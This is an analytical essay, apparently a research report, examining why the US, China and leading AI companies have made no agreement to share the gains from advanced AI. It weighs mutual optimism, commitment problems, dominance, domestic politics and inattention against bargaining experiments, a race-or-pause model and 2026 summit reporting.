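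Baseball uses the final-offer rule for some salary disputes. Farmer, Pecorino and Stango (2004) found that players who made unusually aggressive demands were more likely to end up in arbitration and did worse financially as a result. This is easier to explain if the players overrated their case than if they were using private information well. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* lists the baseball study, along with Merlo and Tang's, as evidence that mutually optimistic parties often fail to settle. The evidence from arbitration therefore counts against optimism being the only cause of failed bargaining, but it may still be one of several.

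A survey of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania supports the same reading. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews the survey, in which each side named the other districts it considered comparable for setting pay. The two sides chose self-serving comparisons, and districts where the choices differed more had more trouble reaching agreement. Autor cautions that the answers may have been strategic and that some third factor might explain both the comparisons and the strikes. The courtroom experiments were designed to avoid this ambiguity.

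### Confidence in simulated wars

In a lawsuit, both sides can fall back on a court. *Overconfidence in Wargames* (Johnson and colleagues, 2006) studied a setting closer to rivalry between states, in which volunteers played the leaders of countries in a simulated crisis. Before the game, they predicted how well they would do compared with the other players. On average they overestimated how well they would do, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and more likely to attack.

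The researchers did not assign confidence at random, so they could not show that it caused the attacks. A taste for competition might produce both high predictions and aggressive play. Attacking is also a more drastic choice than declining to sign an agreement, and people may attack more readily in a game than they would in office.

Spamann distinguishes an exaggerated belief that one is better than other people from the bias that comes with a role. The players in the war game were confident before it began, while Spamann's law students became confident after being arbitrarily assigned a role. This distinction matters for AI because a new leader could open the way to a deal if confidence belongs mainly to individual leaders, but would soon share that confidence if it comes mainly from the role.

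### What carries over to governments and companies

If the parties to an AI race were as optimistic as Watanabe's litigants, y would be 0.66. Two risk-neutral companies would then refuse every fixed split unless both saw at least a 40% chance that racing would destroy a prize that signing would preserve. Two governments with logarithmic utility could still reach a deal. If the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser 1, as assumed earlier, the more confident government would demand about 6,700 units and the other about 640, leaving more than 2,600 to divide. This level of optimism could therefore easily explain a refusal by companies, but would not by itself explain one by governments that fear ruin.

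Governments and large companies, unlike the students, employ analysts to study rivals, and some ask a separate team to argue that the official view is wrong. That is a more thorough version of listing one's own weaknesses, and it reveals nothing to the other side if the results stay private. But the analysts work for one side too, and the experiments suggest that this alone may bias them. Their work helps only if the person who decides on the agreement takes it seriously.

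The way organisations choose leaders can create mutual optimism even if no individual is biased. For example, two equally matched countries might each have five candidates to lead a national AI programme. The candidates' estimates of their own country's chances average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If each country picks its most confident candidate, the two leaders will put their chances at about 62% on average, which gives a y of 0.23. A leader who adopted the average of all five estimates would put them at 50%. Internal dissent is therefore useful, but organisations that promote people for their confidence in the organisation's success tend to lose it.

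Repetition should correct such errors, since an insurer that misjudges thousands of claims will see the losses in its accounts. But experience did not make the California lawyers better at judging offers, perhaps because each could blame a bad result on the judge or jury. Governments will have even less to learn from, because a race for a decisive lead may happen only once. They can still check whether the errors in their analysts' shorter-term forecasts, such as when a rival will release a model of a given capability, consistently favour their own side.

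## What AI states and companies expect, and what holds back agreement

Researchers can compare thousands of lawsuits, but the US and China are in only one AI race. Neither government publishes its private forecasts, so the evidence about their motives is what their leaders say, do and sign. As of 20 November 2026, the two governments had agreed to talk about the dangers of AI, but there was no public sign that either had offered the other a share of the gains.

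### What each side says about its chances

American leaders say they expect to win the AI race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his claim that the US leads China and everyone else and will continue to. The administration named its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

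Chinese leaders make no comparable claim. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the US to superintelligence. They cite Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the US created and spread almost all of the story that China is racing. Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion, though this does not show that Alibaba expects to build it first. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough behind to believe that it can catch up, though he is judging Chinese opinion from outside.

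These statements don't show whether the two governments are mutually optimistic. If the US privately puts its chance of winning at 80%, the two are mutually optimistic as long as China puts its own above 20%, which a country that only hopes to catch up might well do. But American officials could promise victory in public while privately putting their chance at 55%. If Chinese officials put theirs at 35%, the two governments would be slightly too pessimistic. There appears to be no public measure of what either government privately believes.

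The same gap exists for the leading AI companies. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in favour of policies that speed up American innovation and slow down the country's rivals. Such policies would help Meta, but his support for them doesn't show how likely he thinks Meta is to beat OpenAI or Anthropic. Heavy investment is also a poor measure of confidence, because a 20% chance of an enormous prize can justify it as easily as a 60% chance.

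Surveys of AI researchers and the public don't show who respondents expect to win the race to advanced AI, let alone what a president or a chief executive expects. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers gave, in aggregate, an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. In an October 2025 poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

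Governments' actions are better evidence than their statements, but they can be just as hard to interpret. The US has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. On 16 November 2026 the US tightened the controls again, to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that in the same week Trump suggested China could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. A president might make that offer because he is confident of staying ahead and would give up little by selling old chips, or because he doubts that AI will ever give anyone a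 decisive lead.

### What governments and companies have signed

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the September meeting they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for defusing serious incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose.

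US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November. The governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and warn each other of serious incidents. They had not committed to slowing development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Accounts differ on what Trump and Xi agreed about AI at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on basic safety rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation the same day. On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on precautions, according to Sputnik Türkiye's *ABD Başkanı Trump* (2026). Chinese state media reported only Xi's call for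 more communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). These accounts are compatible if Trump accepts an understanding with China but rejects global rules. None of them gives the terms of an agreement, so it is safest to assume that the two leaders agreed only on a general aim. They expected to meet again in Miami in December.

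None of the reported terms divides the gains from AI. The dialogue covers benefits but commits neither side to sharing them. The same governments can bargain over exact amounts when they want to. In September, their trade officials agreed to recommend lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction.

Two American initiatives from the same month also concern safety. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Earlier that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress and global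 cooperation. He committed Anthropic to having such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, as reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026). Auditors and evaluators may make a company safer, but they do not give anyone else a claim on its profits.

### Why a pause may be easier to agree on than a division

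Rivals that each expect to win may still have good reason to agree on safety. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing removes the risk but slows a state down. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 - W, and a catastrophe -C to both states, where W is the winner's advantage and C is the severity of the catastrophe.

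A state will pause if its rival also pauses and

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 - e^(-0.15/σ)) × (1 - p) - 1,

where p is its chance of winning when both make the same choice and σ is the uncertainty about the outcome of the race. A state will pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) - 1) × (1 - p) - 1.

The table applies these formulas to four cases.

| Case | Both states can keep to a pause if C is at least | A race between them is unstable if C is at least |
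|---|---|---|
| Even odds, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| One state is 90% likely to win (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 3.7 | 1.0 |

When the two states have even odds of winning and C is between 1.6 and 8.9, either both pause or both race, depending on whether each trusts the other to pause. When one state is far ahead and C is between 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the follower races, because recklessness gives the follower its only real chance of winning.

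Uncertainty (σ) helps because it reduces the reward for recklessness. At σ = 0.1, a state with even odds can raise its chance of winning to 82% by racing while its rival pauses. At σ = 0.2, the same move raises it to only 68%. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas somebody always wins, so σ measures doubt about who will win, although they describe it partly as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

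The states in the model agree on the odds of winning. If each instead uses its own estimate, mutual optimism makes a pause easier. When both put their chance of winning at 70%, the value of C at which a pause can hold falls from 1.6 to about 0.55. A confident state expects to win safely if both pause, so it gains little by taking risks. If risk-neutral, these states would also refuse every fixed split of the prize, because each would have to give up the victory it expects. Optimism could therefore be one reason the US and China discuss safety but not how to split the prize. This explanation depends on the model's assumption that a pause preserves the leader's advantage. A government that expected to lose its lead during a pause would be less willing to pause.

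Sharing and pausing also support each other. At even odds and σ = 0.1, a pause can hold for any C above zero if W is at most 0.39, which means the loser keeps at least 61% of the value of a safe victory. A promise to share could give the loser that much if the winner kept it.

The model is of limited use for studying timing because its states choose only once. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that in a longer game a state would pause until further safety work was worth less to it than getting ahead of its rival. They also argue that states increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a pause more likely. Most of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including an open letter with over 30,000 signatures and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This evidence is a better guide to concern among researchers and the public than to what governments now believe. The paper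 has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the letter and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks when the parties to a limit on AI training should relax it. He suggests that their incentives may be sensitive to the gap between the leading country and the next, and assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the gap were larger and the leader mainly wanted to reduce risk, he expects the parties would choose conditions for relaxing the limit that match the real danger more closely, even if those conditions were harder to verify and had less precedent. He does not use a formal model, so his argument gives little indication of how large a gap would prevent a deal.

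None of the arms control and environmental treaties he examined sets conditions for ending the whole treaty, and most only regulate how a single country can withdraw. For an agreement to limit AI, he recommends a fixed term, after which a new organisation would decide when to relax the limits. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. This right to withdraw might work for a limit that protects everyone from a dangerous system, but it would ruin a benefit-sharing agreement, because a country about to win could give notice and keep all the benefits.

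### How well the four causes of delay fit

Each of the four causes of delay should leave different traces.

| Cause of delay | What one would expect to see | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Each side expects to win | Leaders refuse concrete offers, and their private odds add up to more than one | No known offers. American leaders predict victory, and the private odds are unknown |
| Each expects events to persuade the other | Leaders put off talks until a particular model release or test | Talks have followed the calendar of summits |
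| Each wants to learn more first | Governments exchange information and try out small agreements | They plan to exchange testing methods and warnings, but have no known trial of sharing |
| Each holds out for better terms | Leaders make rival proposals and try to strengthen their position | No known rival proposals. The US tightened chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit |

The planned exchanges are consistent with the two governments wanting to learn, but only about safety. A government that wanted to know whether a sharing agreement could work might propose a small one, such as a joint fund financed by a modest share of AI revenue. Neither government is known to have proposed one.

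The chip rule looks like an attempt to gain leverage, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But Trump had put off tougher limits, telling reporters he didn't want to insult China just before his visit. The US has reason to restrict chips even if it never expects to negotiate over the gains from AI, because the restrictions help it stay ahead. A war of attrition usually involves at least two rival sets of terms, and neither side has published any.

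The absence of offers counts less against mutual optimism. A government that is sure of winning, and thinks its rival is equally sure, may see no point in proposing a split that the rival would refuse. Mutual optimism is consistent with the absence of offers, but so is any explanation in which nobody seriously considered a deal.

### Promises that the winner could break

Two governments that agree on the odds and want the same division may still not sign an agreement, because neither expects the winner to keep its word. Fearon (1995) listed this commitment problem, alongside private information, among the reasons rational states fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that its usual cause is a large and rapid shift in power. A rising state cannot credibly promise to hold back once it is stronger. If it also cannot offer enough today to compensate, the declining state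 may prefer to fight while it still can. Powell argued that disputes over indivisible goods are commitment problems too, since the two sides could settle them by tossing a coin if they trusted the loser to accept the result.

A benefit-sharing agreement depends entirely on the winner keeping a promise to share. Suppose the winner of 10,000 units of resources has promised half to the loser, and breaking the promise carries some chance of retaliation that would leave the winner with 1 unit. A risk-neutral winner keeps the promise only if that chance is at least 50%. A winner with logarithmic utility, who is more averse to large losses, keeps it if the chance is at least 7.5%. If the promise is for only 500 units, the two thresholds fall to 5% and about 0.6%. A modest agreement is therefore much easier to enforce than an equal split, but if the winner's lead is decisive, the chance of retaliation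 is zero and the winner can safely break any promise, including a modest one.

A government that distrusts its rival might be expected to ask for verification, prefer small deals that take effect at once, and avoid long arguments about shares. The tariff cuts, the incident channel and the silence about shares all fit that pattern. Bessent's warning that the two countries' interests will not always coincide shows at least that his government does not take cooperation for granted. But the commitment problem should also lead a government that wants a deal to look for ways to enforce it, and there is little public sign that either government is doing so for a division of the gains.

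Distrust also does not fully explain a refusal to sign. If both sides expect the winner to break the agreement, they lose little by signing and might do so for the good publicity. The commitment problem explains the lack of serious negotiation better than the lack of a vague declaration.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* offers several answers to the problem. One is for the US and China to grow in step and retaliate against small violations, as they might under an arms control treaty. This works only if each can see what the other is building and no single violation is decisive. The paper concedes that a country might assemble the key technologies in secret, so it suggests that each country could also hand some decisions to AI systems that would punish a violation by the rival, or damage their own country if its leaders broke the deal. Each country would then have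 to verify that the other's systems would do this, which may be as hard as finding a secret laboratory.

The two countries could also build a joint military force, controlled by AI and strong enough to enforce the terms. In the past, such a force would have become the most valuable prize for anyone who could capture it, but the paper suggests that jointly designed AI might be hard to tamper with and easy to check. A gentler option is to merge certain functions until each country depends on the other, as the members of the European Union did, or to develop frontier AI together. The paper is cautiously optimistic that some combination would work, but it acknowledges that leaders may find the most promising mechanisms too strange or untested. Timing is also a problem, because several of these mechanisms need AI that both sides can trust with weapons, and that AI may arrive only after one side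 has pulled ahead. A deal signed early would have to rely on older methods until that AI was available.

### A preference for dominance

A government that wants dominance for its own sake may refuse an equal split even if it is not optimistic, and it might accept losses just to keep its rival behind.

Some American statements fit this. The Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance". At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sputnik Türkiye quotes him as saying that the US will not allow AI data centres to be built outside the country, though the Turkish wording may not match his exactly.

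But a government that only fears Chinese dominance would use much the same language. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. An offer of protection against defeat would help distinguish a frightened government from one that wants to dominate, because only the frightened one should welcome it. Nobody has publicly made the US such an offer, so we can't tell from its behaviour which kind it is. Its willingness to sell older chips suggests that it cares more about keeping a lead than about denying China everything.

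China's public position gives even less support to this explanation. Xi has asked for coordination and human control, but China is behind and so has an obvious interest in asking the leading country to coordinate.

### Doubt about the size of the gains

Leaders may not believe that AI will bring gains worth negotiating over. Rendall and colleagues suggest that policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence. BigGo Finance reports that in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence with interest but did not go into what it means.

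A leader can also expect large gains but doubt that they will produce a decisive lead. In a 2025 essay, Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Other analysts expect espionage to erase any advantage quickly. If they are right, the US and China will still need each other's consent after AI has transformed their economies, and the early opportunity to reach an agreement will remain. A government that believes this has little reason to hurry into one.

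Leaders who doubt that AI matters would probably put little money or political effort into it. Leaders who expect large gains but no decisive lead would probably invest heavily while ignoring insurance against total defeat. The US and China are closer to the second pattern, but that pattern also fits governments that are confident of winning.

Doubt that AI will produce enormous gains helps explain why nobody proposes a deal to share them, more than it explains why a government would refuse one. Someone who thinks the gains will never arrive expects to give up almost nothing by making a promise like the Windfall Clause. A doubtful government should therefore be willing to sign a deal if somebody else negotiates it, unless it fears looking foolish or weak.

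### Domestic politics

A leader who offers China a share of the gains from AI is easy for opponents to attack, and the benefits may arrive long after the leader has left office. Roussel and colleagues list this among their model's omissions. A US president has to think about the next election, and what helps a party win it may be bad for the country in the long run.

If politics is the obstacle, we would expect leaders to choose deals with quick, visible benefits and to change their positions in response to elections and lobbying. The first expectation fits well with a forecast by George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He expected the US and Chinese governments to start with farm trade because it is easier than AI or chips, and said it could help Trump in farming states after his party's losses in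 the midterm elections earlier that month.

The effect of the elections is less clear. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the losses had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. If optimists wait for elections to settle who has power, the weeks after a vote should be a good time for a deal. The reported agreement on guardrails came about two weeks after these elections, but this is weak evidence because it is only one summit, and its date depended on an international meeting.

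Interest groups also make agreement harder. Rendall and colleagues say that technology companies do much of the lobbying that presents AI as a race with China, and compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated foreign threats. The Trump administration has cited the danger of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate AI. Officials also disagree with one another. Bessent said he was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delays in restricting exports of certain Nvidia chips to China. A government divided over chip exports would struggle to agree on what fraction of all future gains to give away.

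Public opinion is a weaker obstacle. Most Americans in the 2025 poll wanted proof of safety before anyone builds superintelligence, which somewhat lowers the political risk for a president who makes a safety agreement. The poll did not measure whether they would accept sharing the gains with China.

### Inattention

The simplest explanation for the lack of a benefit-sharing agreement is that almost nobody in either government has considered one. Most proposals come from researchers, and many are less than two years old. If inattention is the cause, there should be no official position, offer or refusal, and so far there is no public evidence of any.

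Leaders also have little time. Trump and Xi's Shenzhen meeting lasted an hour and, according to various reports, covered tariffs, farm exports, Taiwan, Iran, oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz and AI safety. Even AI chips, one of the most closely watched disputes before the meeting, did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's official summary.

Silence is weak evidence of inattention, however, because a government that had studied the idea and rejected it, or was negotiating in secret, would look the same from outside. The commitment problem could also cause inattention, since officials rarely spend time on agreements they assume nobody can enforce. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. If officials in both capitals agree with him, they may never have asked their analysts what a fair division would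 be.

Inattention is a less convincing explanation of what holds back AI companies. The Windfall Clause has been public since 2020, and the commitment it proposes is much simpler than a treaty between rivals. The steps Amodei proposed for the industry in September 2026 included evaluators and a slower pace, but not a promise to share profits.
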